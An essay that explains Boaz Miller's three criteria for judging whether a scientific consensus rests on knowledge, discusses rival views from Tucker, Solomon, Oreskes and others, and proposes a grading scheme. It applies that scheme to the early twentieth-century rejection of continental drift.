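# Testing the criteria for knowledge-based scientific consensus on historical cases

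## What is a knowledge-based consensus, and how can the idea be tested?

A scientific consensus is very wide agreement among the researchers who study a question. People outside a field often rely on it. Judges turn to it when expert witnesses contradict each other, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments, write consensus statements so that officials don't have to judge the science themselves. Outsiders have little alternative, because the evidence on most scientific questions is too large and too technical for them to check, and even a specialist can check only a small part of it.

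Researchers have also agreed on falsehoods. For decades most American geologists rejected continental drift, and most physicians blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid. Other agreements have held up, such as those on ozone depletion and human-caused global warming. Anyone who had to act on one of these agreements at the time needed a way to tell whether it would hold up. The same problem arises today with unanswered questions, such as whether AI systems could cause human extinction or similarly severe and lasting harm.

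In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) proposed three signs that a consensus is based on knowledge. The people who agree should share standards and basic assumptions, several kinds of evidence should seem to support the same conclusion, and the group should be socially diverse. Where all three hold, he argues, the agreement probably rests on shared knowledge, and an outsider can reasonably believe the claim because the experts agree on it. He leaves open how common such consensuses are in practice. Miller treats rules of this kind as empirical conjectures about which means serve which ends, and he counts the history of science as evidence for or against them, so testing his criteria on historical cases is consistent with his own method.

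### Three ways to agree without knowing

In early 2020 the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK, and ministers at first did not impose one. Two parliamentary committees later saw a degree of groupthink in this and criticised the government for not challenging the advice. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), a short book that restates and extends his account, Miller acknowledges that the committees had the benefit of hindsight but agrees that officials should examine the reasoning behind a consensus before acting on it.

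Miller describes three kinds of consensus that are not based on knowledge. In a *non-cognitive* consensus, people agree in order to achieve something, and would probably have agreed whether or not the claim was true. His example is a 1956 report on the genetic effects of atomic radiation by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists on the committee told the public that any dose of radiation, however small, could cause some mutations, and that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful. They recommended that the average person's reproductive cells receive no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation between conception and age 30.

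In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), John Beatty reconstructed how the committee reached its common position. According to Dellsén's summary of that study in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the members hid from the public how far they disagreed about the size of the uncertainty and the right way to calculate the results, apparently because they feared for their authority. Miller takes two more specific motives from Beatty. The geneticists worried that physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject if the committee's disagreements became public, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty compares the second motive to that of parents who settle their differences in private and give their children a single piece of advice. He adds that experts without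 a good track record have more reason than others to play down their disagreements.

In the published text, the committee acknowledged differences of opinion over exact numbers but insisted that there were none over fundamental conclusions. A careful reader in 1956 would have thought the committee candid and still underestimated the extent of the dispute. Because the text masked some of the disagreement, the committee's apparent agreement was poor evidence on the points in dispute. This does not show that the central claims were false.

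The second possibility is luck. Someone who looks at a stopped watch when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, perhaps even a justified one, but does not know the time, because looking a few minutes earlier would have misled them. Philosophers call this *veritic luck*. A scientific community can be lucky in the same way if it accepts a true theory only because nobody thought of a rival that everyone would have accepted instead.

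Miller's third possibility is *epistemic misfortune*, in which people seem justified in their beliefs but are systematically misled and have little or no chance of discovering this on their own. The available evidence may support a false conclusion. The whole community may share a prejudice, or different prejudices may lead different people to the same falsehood. Ordinary bias does not qualify, because people can sometimes correct it by thinking harder. Miller illustrates the boundary with two of Charles Darwin's opinions. Darwin thought that the peoples he called savages were cognitively inferior to Europeans, and it is unclear whether an upper-class Victorian could have seen them otherwise. He also thought women inferior to men, but he had the means to correct this mistake, since he knew women of comparable ability and had contemporaries who argued for equality. Deciding whether a real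 case qualifies evidently takes some judgment about what people could have noticed.

### Knowledge as the best explanation

Miller's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaks in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard can reasonably infer that there is a mouse, because a mouse explains all this better than anything else does. Agreement among scientists also needs explaining. They might agree because they want to present a united front, by luck, or because something misled them all. To the extent that an observer can rule these out, shared knowledge is the best explanation, and the observer has good reason to believe what the scientists agree on.

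Miller regards this part of the argument as close to trivial, and it is hard to disagree. A defense lawyer may argue that the client's guilt is not the best explanation of the fingerprints without disputing that courts should care about explanations. Miller's three criteria are his answer to the disputable question of when knowledge best explains an agreement. He claims only that a consensus that meets them is *likely* to be knowledge based, since inferences of this sort can fail. The better a consensus meets the criteria, the more likely it is to rest on knowledge.

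Miller requires a knowledge-based consensus to be only approximately true. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it correctly describes a vast range of systems, from bridges to satellites, so it would be unreasonable to count the eighteenth-century consensus on it as a simple error. Miller also defines consensus as what a community jointly *accepts*, meaning what its members take for granted in research and defend when they speak for the group. This need not match what each of them privately believes. Some scientists who worked with caloric, the fluid that people once identified with heat, thought it was real, while others treated it as a useful device, but they all reasoned with it, and that shared use was the consensus. This definition helps historians, who can read what a field taught and published but can rarely find out what its members privately believed.

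### Social calibration

Some apparent agreements involve hardly any agreement. In 1994 a United Nations conference on population in Cairo produced a consensus document that used terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights". The sociologist Saul Halfon argued that the parties reached this consensus mainly by standardizing demographic data while leaving the key terms open to interpretation, which let very different communities act as if they agreed. If Halfon is right, there was no single claim for the consensus to support.

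The criterion of *social calibration* guards against this. It requires those who agree to share three things, which Miller adapts from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms. The first is a formalism, such as the equation f = ma in Newtonian physics. The second is an ontological scheme, a picture of what the world contains, for instance that matter consists of particles. The third is a set of evidential standards, which are model solutions that show how to approach a problem and what counts as solving it. Members of the consensus need not all use the same formalism in their daily work, as long as they accept each other's.

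Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher of science, thinks this is too lenient. He contrasts an *essential* consensus, in which a group decides on the same thing by shared standards, with an *accidental* one, in which individuals reach the same answer for their own reasons. The standard example of an accidental consensus is an opinion poll, where respondents may have understood the question differently and rewording it can change the result. Fuller suspects that agreement among scientists who share only equations and standards is much the same, and that deep conceptual differences lie beneath it. Miller agrees that an accidental consensus cannot be knowledge based, but he denies that scientists must also share an interpretation. Physicists who favor rival interpretations of quantum mechanics still have enough common ground for research, because they all represent quantum states with the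 same mathematics and are bound by the derivations it permits.

Miller accepts, though, that the consensus on quantum mechanics covers only what all the interpretations have in common, which is the theory's empirical content. An outsider can't use it to decide whether there are many worlds. The claim under assessment therefore has to be narrowed until everyone in the supposed consensus accepts it in the same sense. A historian who skips this step can easily credit a community with more agreement than it had.

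### From independent witnesses to apparent consilience

The second criterion has a longer history. It starts from the intuition that agreement counts for more when people reach it independently, which the epistemologist Alvin Goldman made precise. If a thousand followers repeat whatever their guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. A second person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This requires the two people to have reached the belief by routes that are at least partly causally independent. Two separate experiments would meet this requirement, as would hearing the claim from a colleague and then examining it critically.

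Miller thinks this is too strict, given how science works. Researchers divide the labor and build on one another's results, which makes their views causally dependent, yet large groups who work this way do better than isolated individuals. Most people also think that critical discussion improves a conclusion. And people who reach the same view in isolation may do so for incompatible reasons, which would violate social calibration. Part of Goldman's idea remains, though. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts should still aspire to weigh the evidence for themselves, even if the rest of us need not.

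Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, moved the test from individuals to groups. On his account, shared knowledge best explains a consensus that is uncoerced, uniquely heterogeneous and large. Soviet biologists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation fails the first condition because dissenters risked the Gulag. "Uniquely heterogeneous" means that, apart from knowledge, the members share nothing that could explain their agreement, such as an interest, ideology, bias or power relationship. Tucker is thinking of a controlled experiment in which the subjects differ in every respect except the treatment, so the treatment must have produced the effect. The group must be large because a few very different people might agree by chance, whereas Tucker thinks a large number would not.

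The main challenge to this is in Miriam Solomon's *Social Empiricism* (2001). Solomon uses the term "decision vectors" for whatever inclines a scientist toward a theory. Some are empirical, such as an impressive prediction, and others are not, such as ideology, pride and a taste for simplicity. She concludes from historical cases that the non-empirical ones sometimes happen to add up, so that a whole field settles on one theory even though a rival has successes of its own. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare. Miller thinks she is right that unrelated influences can add up to agreement, and gives the acid theory of ulcers as an example. His survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives a simpler example. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental points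 of doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and this coincidence gives that view no epistemic credit.

Tucker replied with a piece of probability. Let C stand for a consensus, K for shared knowledge, and B₁ to Bₙ for the biases of n subgroups. As Tucker reads her, Solomon must hold that

P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K).

For the left side to be larger, each bias would have to make agreement very likely and knowledge would have to make it very unlikely, and Tucker finds both implausible. Miller disputes both judgments. When groups have many interests, some are almost bound to coincide, so the individual factors on the left need not be small. People who all know something may also fail to agree because of rivalry, misunderstanding or poor communication, so assuming that the right side is large begs the question.

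Tucker has a fallback. Multiply enough numbers smaller than one and the product shrinks toward zero, however large each of them is. With every factor at 0.9, ten subgroups give about 0.35 and fifty give about 0.005. Miller's answer is that the product measures the wrong thing, namely the chance of agreement without a single dissenter, and that is tiny anyway. Suppose each of 100 people is 95% likely to believe a claim. The chance that all 100 believe it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that 90 or more believe it is the sum, for k = 0 to 10 dissenters, of

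C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k dissenters out of 100. This comes to 0.9885, or about 99%. So anyone who insists on unanimity will almost never find a consensus, even in a group where everybody leans heavily the same way, and a few dissenters do not disprove one.

The calculation is a slightly weaker answer to Tucker than it seems. It applies whatever the reason each person is 95% likely to agree, which is what Miller needs, since strong biases will then produce a near-consensus as readily as knowledge will. But the result depends heavily on the 95% figure. If each person is only 80% likely to believe the claim, the chance of 90 or more believers drops to about 0.6%, no better than the earlier chance of unanimity. Weak and unrelated biases would therefore seldom yield a consensus, and to that extent Tucker was right. The formula also assumes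 that people make up their minds independently. Colleagues train, read and hire one another, which makes lopsided agreement more common than the formula implies, and this favors Solomon's view.

According to Miller, Goldman and Tucker value independence and heterogeneity only because they expect people with little in common to form their views in different ways. A pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is probably in the sample, since an artifact of one instrument would not appear in the others. Different disciplines often bring different evidence. On whether a chemical harms people, for example, toxicologists bring animal experiments and epidemiologists bring studies of human populations. But even a thoroughly mixed group may have relied on the same study, so Miller asks about the evidence directly.

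*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires that the consensus rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support it. It also requires that the group not ignore, overlook or suppress any available evidence that seems to count against the claim. This second requirement is easy to miss and probably the more demanding.

Miller requires only "apparent" convergence because showing that the evidence really does converge would require a way to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other, and Miller sees three obstacles to that. First, there are many ways to do it, and they give different answers for the same body of evidence. In medicine, for example, a widely used hierarchy ranks randomized trials above observational studies, but people who apply it in different ways can reach different conclusions. Second, choosing one method because most scientists favor it would be circular,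 since the worth of a consensus is what is in question. Third, every method leaves room for judgment, so reasonable people may disagree about whether the evidence converges. The weaker requirement is also easier to apply to the past, because historians can recover how the evidence appeared at a given date. Its drawback is that a community can meet it in good faith even when an experiment that nobody has done would provide decisive contrary evidence.

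### Why diversity is a separate criterion

Weighing evidence takes judgment, and judgment depends partly on who is judging, so Miller adds the criterion of *social diversity*, which requires that those who agree differ in background, interests, funding and institutions. In the 2024 book, Miller mentions men and women, researchers from the private and public sectors, and liberals and conservatives.

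Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that diversity matters for more than the varied evidence it produces, so a consensus that already has such evidence still needs it. In the experiment, scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant correlation, and chemists find that smoke loses some of its carcinogenic effect in open air. No dubious assumption seems to run through all the studies, so the consensus appears to meet the second criterion very well. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid, directly or indirectly, for every study. The studies have not changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. A better explanation is that the industry encouraged leading researchers to produce results that suited it, and those results persuaded everyone else.

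One could object that the evidence in this story never truly converged, so a sharper test of evidence would have been enough. Miller concedes this is possible, but says one would still need to notice the missing diversity to discover the flaw. The objection is also weaker than it might seem, because his second criterion requires only that the evidence appear to converge, and an outsider who can see only that appearance has every reason to ask who paid for it.

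Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of medicine, raises an objection that is harder to answer. He thinks a purely evidential assessment is possible if the procedures behind a consensus take in all the available evidence, assess it on several relevant criteria, and limit how freely individuals can interpret it. He grants that diversity often helps with the first two conditions, but argues that it is not necessary in principle and that too much of it works against the third, which more rigorous methods would serve better. Miller doubts that methods can restrain interpretation without help from people who are inclined to interpret the evidence differently, partly for historical reasons. For a long time biologists described the sperm as active in fertilization and the egg as passive, and so overlooked what the egg does. In his view, they had methods but lacked colleagues who would have recognized the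 stereotype.

This suggests a second use for diversity, which is to guard against influences less foreseeable than tobacco money or the researchers' smoking habits. Miller compares general diversity to the design of a randomized trial, which has to balance factors nobody thought of as well as age and sex. A varied community also thinks of more rival theories, which lowers the chance that it holds a true one by luck. The smoking case strongly supports diversity in the interests at stake. The argument for general diversity is weaker, because it relies on historical examples and on a correlation between social background and ways of solving problems. It also has to answer the objection that scientists produced good theories for centuries while excluding most of humanity. Miller replies that diversity comes in degrees, and that some of those old agreements may have been less knowledge-based than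 people supposed.

### How much dissent a consensus can contain

Tucker counts an agreement as a consensus only when no expert dissents. For Miller, very wide agreement is enough if the dissenters stand outside the mainstream. Universities teach as fact that HIV causes AIDS, and the claim guides research, treatment and prevention. A few scientists deny it, but there is a consensus on it by any useful definition. Others prefer a numerical threshold. The philosopher Peter Vickers, for example, looks for agreement among at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community.

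Some disagreement may be reassuring. Complete unanimity in a large and varied field can make people suspect that someone has silenced the doubters. Dellsén makes a related argument about disagreement on *other* questions in the same field, which is what the geneticists of 1956 thought they had to hide. Suppose experts agree on one theory but disagree about several neighboring ones. Dellsén proves that their disagreement strengthens the case for thinking the agreed theory justified exactly when such disagreement is more probable among experts whose consensus is justified than among experts whose consensus is not. He thinks this condition usually holds, because a group that has agreed on an unjustified theory probably agrees too easily and would tend to agree on the neighboring questions as well. Other information can outweigh or cancel this reason for trusting the theory. Still, the argument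 suggests that hiding the disagreement damaged the authority the committee meant to protect, at least among readers who reason as Dellsén recommends.

It can be hard to tell a marginal dissent from a live controversy, particularly when somebody is paying for the dissent. For decades tobacco companies funded research and advocacy that disputed the harm of smoking. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) proposed that dissent is illegitimate when four conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the dissenters' research breaks established standards, they tolerate risks to the public more readily than risks to producers, and those two sets of risks fall on different people. This fits tobacco but not those who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who question childhood vaccines, since they work against the financial interests of drug companies. Miller has suggested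 other conditions, which concern the political legitimacy of the process, the fair distribution of risks, and thresholds of evidence that leave it possible to learn something. These involve political judgments that would be very hard to reconstruct for, say, 1930. For a historical test it seems better to ask how many dissenters there were, what standing they had, and whether anyone answered them.

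### Asking how the agreement came about

Miller's criteria apply to a finished agreement. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes comes at the problem from the other end. In 2007 she defended the consensus on human-caused warming by the qualities of the theory, such as its successful predictions and its survival of attempts to refute it. Miller objected that the consensus then does no work. By those standards the theory would deserve just as much belief if only a minority of climate scientists accepted it. In 2019 Oreskes turned to the community, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, for whom scientific knowledge has to come through open criticism among people with different perspectives. Oreskes now asks five questions, and confidence in a consensus requires a yes to each:

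- Do the members of the community bring different perspectives, in their ideas, theoretical commitments, preferred methods and personal values?
- Have they applied different methods and considered diverse lines of evidence?
- Have dissenting views had ample opportunity to get a hearing and serious consideration?
- Is the community open to new information and capable of self-criticism?
- Is it demographically diverse, for example in age, gender, race and country of origin?

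The second question largely matches apparent consilience, and the first and last cover much of social diversity. The third and fourth go further, because they concern how the community behaved as it reached agreement. None of the questions quite matches social calibration.

Miller used to think accounts of this type inadequate because a good process does not guarantee a good result. A community can invite criticism from all sides and still contain nobody imaginative enough to think of the right alternative. He still makes this argument but now calls the two approaches complementary. Oreskes asks how a community should reach a consensus that deserves trust, while Miller asks how to assess one that already exists. In practice, both questions require looking at much the same facts, since nobody can judge whether evidence converges without asking how researchers produced it and whether they took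 other explanations seriously. One disagreement remains, because Oreskes's approach, as Miller reads it, assumes that a scientific community aims at consensus, so that a hard-won agreement is a sign that inquiry is working. If Solomon is right that agreement and dissent both come from an accidental mix of influences, then even a consensus that followed vigorous debate needs a further check on what explains it.

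The third and fourth questions are a useful supplement for historical cases. Archives may not show whether contrary evidence was suppressed in a general sense, but they often show whether journals printed it and whether anyone replied.

### Scoring a past consensus

To test the criteria on a historical case, an assessor first states the exact claim on which people agreed. The assessor then chooses a cutoff date, considers only what somebody could have known by then, and grades each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. Only then does the assessor compare the result with what later research established.

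Miller says the conditions come in degrees but offers no scale for them. The grades below therefore add to his account, though they stay close to his definitions.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social calibration | Members accept the same exact claim and share evidential standards, formalism and basic assumptions | Members accept the same claim, but a sizable group applies different standards | Members mean different things by the claim, or have no common standard for settling it |
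| Apparent consilience | Several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and members have answered the known contrary evidence | Support comes mostly from one kind of evidence, or some of the answers are thin | One line of evidence carries the claim, or members ignore or suppress contrary evidence |
| Social diversity | Members differ in background and institutions, and in the interests and funding most likely to bias this question | Members differ in some of these respects but not in others that matter | Nearly all members share an interest, funder or background that could explain the agreement |

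Since Miller requires all three conditions, a consensus passes when it meets all of them and fails when even one is unmet. It is borderline when no condition is unmet but at least one is only partly met. The imaginary agreement on passive smoking has good evidence and fails only on diversity. The borderline grade is essential for older cases because women and people from poorer countries had little access to science for most of its history. A strict demand for demographic diversity would fail almost every consensus before the late twentieth century, including the sound ones.

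Much depends on the first step, because two claims from the same committee's report can get different grades. The geneticists' 1956 report claimed that radiation causes mutations and that most detectable ones are harmful. The committee members shared the standards of experimental genetics and could cite work on fruit flies, corn and mice, so calibration looks met for this claim and consilience looks at least close to met. The report also included a numerical claim. Six of the geneticists estimated how many mutant genes the next generation would inherit if every American received a dose of 10 roentgens. Their best guesses clustered around 5 million, each with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and some of their colleagues did not find the calculation very meaningful. For this claim, calibration is partly met at best, and the evidence is an extrapolation from mice and flies.

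Judging each case as of a set date guards against hindsight. A historian who knows that a theory failed will tend to find the neglected paper that refuted it and wonder why nobody paid attention. At the time, that paper may have reported just one of dozens of anomalies, most of which proved unimportant. A fair test is whether a well-informed outsider at that date could have found the contrary evidence and seen that nobody had answered it.

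Comparison with the later verdict can reveal two kinds of error. A consensus is *wrongly passed* if it met the criteria and later research overturned it. It is *wrongly withheld* if it failed the criteria and later research confirmed it. A single error of either kind would not refute Miller, since he promises likelihood and not certainty, but repeated wrongly passed cases would undermine the claim that his criteria pick out knowledge. Wrongly withheld cases need more careful reading. When Miller calls a consensus not knowledge based, he means that the agreement adds no support of its own, and he stresses that the claim may still be true and warranted. The members' evidence may be compelling, and someone able to judge it could rightly accept the claim on that basis. An outsider who applied the criteria to a wrongly withheld case would lose one reason to believe something true but gain no reason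 to disbelieve it.

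## Would the criteria have exposed the rejection of continental drift?

Continental drift is the slow sideways movement of the continents over geological time. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed a full theory of it in 1912. Most geologists rejected it for the next half century, then accepted it within a few years in the 1960s as part of plate tectonics. The case therefore contains two agreements to score, a false one that the continents stay where they are and a true one that they move. The grades below are this report's own, based on Miller's definitions, and do not come from any published scoring of the case.

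### Wegener's theory and its critics

Nineteenth-century geologists mostly explained mountains by supposing that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its surface wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. In the version that Eduard Suess made popular in Europe, land could collapse into ocean floor and ocean floor could become land. This explained why India, Africa and South America share fossils, since the land that once joined them could have sunk. In North America, James Dwight Dana taught that the continents and oceans had always been in the same places.

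*Continental Drift*, Oreskes's short history of the subject, describes three findings that ruled out the shrinking-Earth theory. Folded strata in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of shortening, far more than cooling could produce. Radioactive rocks release heat, so the Earth was not simply cooling. Gravity measurements indicated that mountains float on denser material below, a balance called isostasy, so continents, which are made of light rock, could not sink to become ocean floor.

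The fossils seemed to require a connection between the continents, but isostasy ruled out a sunken one. Wegener proposed that the continents had once touched and had since moved apart. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and so do belts of folded rock. Many regions contain fossils and deposits typical of climates they no longer have, which makes sense if the land moved from one climate zone to another. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, notes that geologists working in Africa and India had already inferred a former connection from the fossil links as early as the 1870s.

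Wegener had no adequate force to explain how the continents moved. He suggested the tides, the Earth's rotation and a push away from the poles. Fano and Macchia recount in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and others showed with a few calculations that these were far too weak. In an authoritative 1924 book, Jeffreys also argued from earthquake data that the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, was too stiff to let the crust move.

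Other scientists proposed better mechanisms. John Joly, an Irish geologist, thought radioactive heat melted the layer under the continents from time to time. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the strongest American defender of drift, thought continents might slide downhill over a glassy layer. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that heat drives slow currents in the mantle, which rise under the mid-ocean ridges, sink at the ocean deeps and drag the continents along. Critics objected that earthquake waves require a rigid mantle, but Holmes replied that a material can be rigid under sudden stress and still flow under stress that lasts for ages. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which was evidence that the mantle yields, at least vertically.

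In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. Historians often describe it as the event that turned Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively. It also argues that the hostile papers were not good enough to justify rejecting every form of the theory.

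In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered American geologists another explanation for the fossils, that narrow land bridges like the isthmus of Panama had risen between the continents and later sunk. Alexander du Toit, a South African, gathered the geological evidence for drift in *Our Wandering Continents* (1937), but according to Oreskes the book had little impact in North America. In 1944 Holmes defended drift again in a textbook, and Willis called the theory a fairytale.

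### How geologists changed their minds

Magnetic evidence reopened the question. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. In the 1950s two British groups, led by P.M.S. Blackett and S.K. Runcorn, found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks from every continent should record the same polar path, but by the late 1950s comparisons involving India and Australia pointed to moving continents.

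The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of mantle currents. Hess proposed that ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, spreads outward and descends at the trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile established that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, independently combined the two ideas and predicted that a spreading sea floor would carry parallel stripes of normally and reversely magnetized rock. If the floor moved away from a ridge at 2 centimeters a year, for example, a million years without a reversal would leave a stripe 20 kilometers wide on that side. By 1966 scientists had confirmed the prediction using large magnetic surveys of the sea floor that the US Navy had paid for for military reasons.

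In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, described the crust as a set of rigid plates on a sphere. The motion of one plate relative to another is then a rotation about an axis through the Earth's center. A point at an angle θ from that axis moves at speed

v = ωR sin θ,

where ω is the rate of rotation and R is the Earth's radius. A single rotation therefore fixes the speed and direction of motion along the whole boundary between two plates, which researchers could compare with observations. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

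### The standards American geologists shared

Oreskes attributes the American rejection of drift to three earlier commitments, not to the lack of a mechanism. She argues that there was a lively debate about mechanisms and that many geologists thought Holmes had found the right one.

One of the American geologists' commitments was to the method of multiple working hypotheses, which the Chicago geologist T.C. Chamberlin had named. A good scientist was supposed to collect observations and weigh several explanations of them, and Americans associated this with democracy. Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for support. The seismologist Harry Fielding Reid, reviewing Wegener's book in 1922, compared it to earlier attempts to deduce the Earth's features from a hypothesis, all of which had failed.

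Another commitment was to a particular version of isostasy. John Henry Pratt had explained the balance by differences in the density of the crust, and George Airy by differences in its thickness, with mountains having deep roots like icebergs. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie assumed Pratt's model and used it to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Drift would have squeezed and thickened the crust in places, which did not fit Pratt's model. But as Fano and Macchia point out, the success of Pratt's model did not show that Airy's was incompatible with the American data.

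The last was uniformitarianism, the principle of interpreting the past by what happens in the present. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossil animals by assuming that tropical latitudes had always had tropical faunas. That assumption might fail if the continents had been arranged differently.

Pellegrini (2019) compares this explanation with rival accounts that blame American chauvinism or the difficulty of testing drift with the techniques then available. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite, doubts that the official method had much influence. His example is Rollin Chamberlin, T.C. Chamberlin's son, who listed eighteen objections to drift in 1926. Giere thinks Rollin cared more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than about following his father's method.

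Whichever explanation is right, American opponents of drift meet the criterion of social calibration. Believers in fixed continents disagreed about other things, such as how mountains formed and whether the Earth's axis had shifted, but they meant the same thing when they denied that continents move apart. They also shared a method and a way of calculating isostasy. If Oreskes is right, these shared standards helped to cause the error. Social calibration can establish that people agree on one claim, but it does not protect against misleading shared standards.

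### Objections to drift and evidence for it

Those who rejected drift had some good arguments. The forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, and nobody had measured any movement. The idea that rigid continents could push through the ocean floor was physically implausible, and plate tectonics does not bring it back, because in that theory the continents ride on plates that include ocean floor.

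The opponents' answers to the evidence for drift were worse. Before 1933, the usual explanation of the fossils was that the land connecting the continents had sunk, which contradicted isostasy because the rock would have been too light to sink. The land bridges had the same defect. Oreskes calls them ad hoc, because the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain. Nobody had a ready alternative explanation of the ancient climates, and the land bridges did not explain the matching rocks.

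Fano and Macchia tried to weigh all this as a geologist of the 1930s could have done. For each kind of evidence they estimated how probable it would be if the continents drift and if they don't:

| Evidence | If continents drift | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No measured movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
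| American data that fit Pratt's model | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Dividing the first number in each row by the second and multiplying the six results gives 81, so the combined evidence is 81 times more probable if drift is true than if it is false. Fano and Macchia gave drift a prior probability of only 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, to allow for its speculative character and for uniformitarian doubts. The final odds are therefore 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81. They conclude that rejecting drift was irrational, or at least that pursuing it was rational.

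The weaker conclusion is safer because the result depends on the assumed probabilities. With a prior of 0.01, the same evidence gives drift a probability of only 0.45. Someone who thought land bridges plausible might put the probability of the fossils without drift at 0.5, which alone would lower the result to about 0.46. The table also omits Jeffreys's argument that the mantle was too stiff. If that evidence was four times as probable without drift, the result falls to about 0.52. A reasonable geologist could have thought drift somewhat less likely than not, but it is hard to find plausible numbers that make its probability negligible.

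For about 1930, the criterion of apparent consilience seems partly met. Opponents had discussed the theory at length, their physical objections were serious, and Holmes's reply was new. A stricter assessor could call it unmet because opponents had no good answer to the climate evidence. By about 1950, "unmet" is the better grade. Du Toit's book was thirteen years old and Holmes's textbook six. The *American Journal of Science* had printed discussions of du Toit's book in 1943, so Americans had not suppressed it, but they had still largely set aside the geological case and the best available mechanism. A diligent outsider could have found both books and noticed this.

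### Field experience and opinion

American geologists worked for universities, government surveys and oil companies, and no single funder stood to gain from the view that continents were fixed. Their geographical experience was less varied. Much of the best evidence for drift was in the Southern Hemisphere, and NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists had research interests there.

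Opinion elsewhere suggests that this mattered. Solomon found in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* that scientists who favored drift tended to have field experience in the Southern Hemisphere, as Holmes did, or an existing interest in sideways movement as a cause of mountains. Opponents tended to belong to the gradualist tradition in geology, and Jeffreys's prestige and mathematics often impressed them. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* goes further and describes the early supporters as almost exclusively southern. Oreskes found European reactions more favorable than American ones, though Europe was divided, as Jeffreys's opposition shows.

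The American opponents of drift therefore do not seem to meet the social diversity criterion at either date, because nearly all of them shared a background that could explain their agreement. An assessor in 1930 could have noticed that opinions about drift varied with geography without knowing that drift was true. Checking the usual demographic categories would have been less informative. Geologists on both sides were overwhelmingly men of European descent, so the absence of other groups cannot explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans or South Africans.

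### Was the rejection a consensus?

The result so far assumes that the relevant community was American. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united in opposing the theory and even calling it unscientific. She treats this as a real failure that needs explaining. Vickers, who looks for near-unanimity in a diverse community, considered the belief in fixed continents as a possible counterexample to his approach. According to Glenn Branch's 2024 review of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers concluded that the belief had neither near-unanimous nor diverse support. Solomon also describes worldwide dissent before the 1960s.

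These claims are compatible. Fano and Macchia say that most geologists preferred a static Earth from the 1910s to the 1950s, but a respectable minority could still have supported drift. Holmes thought continents moved, and his textbook became the standard one in English outside the United States. The young British scientists who later did much of the work on magnetism and plates learned from it, so it is hard to call drift a marginal view in Britain.

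Even the American agreement had exceptions. One was Daly, a Harvard professor. According to *Direct and Indirect Evidence*, the seismologist Beno Gutenberg told Caltech students that drift might be among the causes of earthquakes. Chester Longwell, a prominent American geologist, wrote in 1926 that the hypothesis promised to solve some troublesome puzzles, as Oreskes reports. There was probably still a consensus in Miller's sense, but it is unknown whether 95% of American geologists would have called fixed continents an established fact.

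The case tests different things depending on which scientific community is considered. Worldwide, there was no consensus in 1930 or 1950 for an outsider to defer to, so the criteria have nothing to expose. Among American scientists, there was a consensus of sorts against drift, but it fails the criteria. The criteria therefore do not wrongly accept the rejection of drift as a knowledge-based consensus in either case.

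This flexibility is a problem because a defender of consensus could explain away almost any past mistake by finding dissenters abroad. The assessor should decide who belongs to the community before looking at the verdict. The natural rule is to include everyone with relevant expertise, whatever their country, because rocks in South Africa are also evidence about American geologists' claims. Vickers is right by that rule. But an American student or official in 1950 could easily have mistaken the local agreement for a general one, so it is still worth scoring the American community separately to test whether the criteria would have warned them.

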